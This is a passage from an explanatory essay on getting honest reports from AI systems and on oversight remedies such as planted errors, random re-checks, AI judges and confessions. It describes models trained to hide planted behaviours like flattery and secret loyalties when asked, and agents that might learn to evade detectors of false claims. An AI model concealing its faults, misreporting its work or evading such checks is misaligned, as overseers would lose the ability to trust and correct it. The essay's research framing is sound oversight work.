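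Punishment has a more predictable effect. *AuditBench* (2026) gave models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalties, and then trained them not to admit to these when asked. The models confessed less often, but the behaviours remained. A developer who penalised a model each time it confessed could accidentally get the same result, and the drop in confessions would not be evidence that the model had fewer faults.

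To avoid this, developers can reward honesty separately from the work. Yang and colleagues suggest testing graders with three reports on identical work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the work but different scores for reporting. They also warn that training against an imperfect detector of false claims may teach agents to evade it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two further by putting honest reporting in an add-on, which developers switch off while the main model works. Training the add-on to be extremely cautious can't make the main model less capable.

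### Cost and the wish to know

| Remedy | Rate it mainly raises | Main cost | What the overseer has to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Inspection, while measuring all three | Writing realistic errors and removing them afterwards | An honest estimate of what the record misses |
| Random re-checks | Inspection | Expert time, mostly spent on good work | A record that may look worse |
| Pay for consistency | Inspection | Bonuses and repeated questions | Careful ratings more than cheap ones |
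| Adaptive rewards | Inspection by an AI auditor | A second model and a reliable count of missed errors | Fewer wrong answers, even at the price of more refusals |
| AI judges | Inspection and reporting | Little per item, plus checks on the judge | Objections from a judge that is sometimes wrong |
| Hindsight feedback | Detection | A simulator, or a delay | Good outcomes more than quick approval |
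| Confessions | Reporting | Extra training and someone to read them | Admissions, without punishing them |

Using AI judges and asking for a report are the cheapest methods, so they make sense as a first step. But their findings are also easy to overrule, as OpenAI overruled its testers before the GPT-4o update.

Every remedy in the table depends on the overseer wanting to find errors. An overseer who prefers a clean record can adopt any of them in a form that finds very little. The company in the first example could plant only obvious errors. If its reviewers caught 95% of them, their 30 recorded errors would imply a true total of about 32, and the company could cite this as evidence that its reviewers missed almost nothing. It could also choose a lenient AI judge, or ask for confessions only about rules that the model never breaks.

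Better tools won't fix the problem when the people who commission the checks also benefit from a good result. Someone else has to choose the planted errors, draw the random sample and pay the checkers, as happened in Gujarat.
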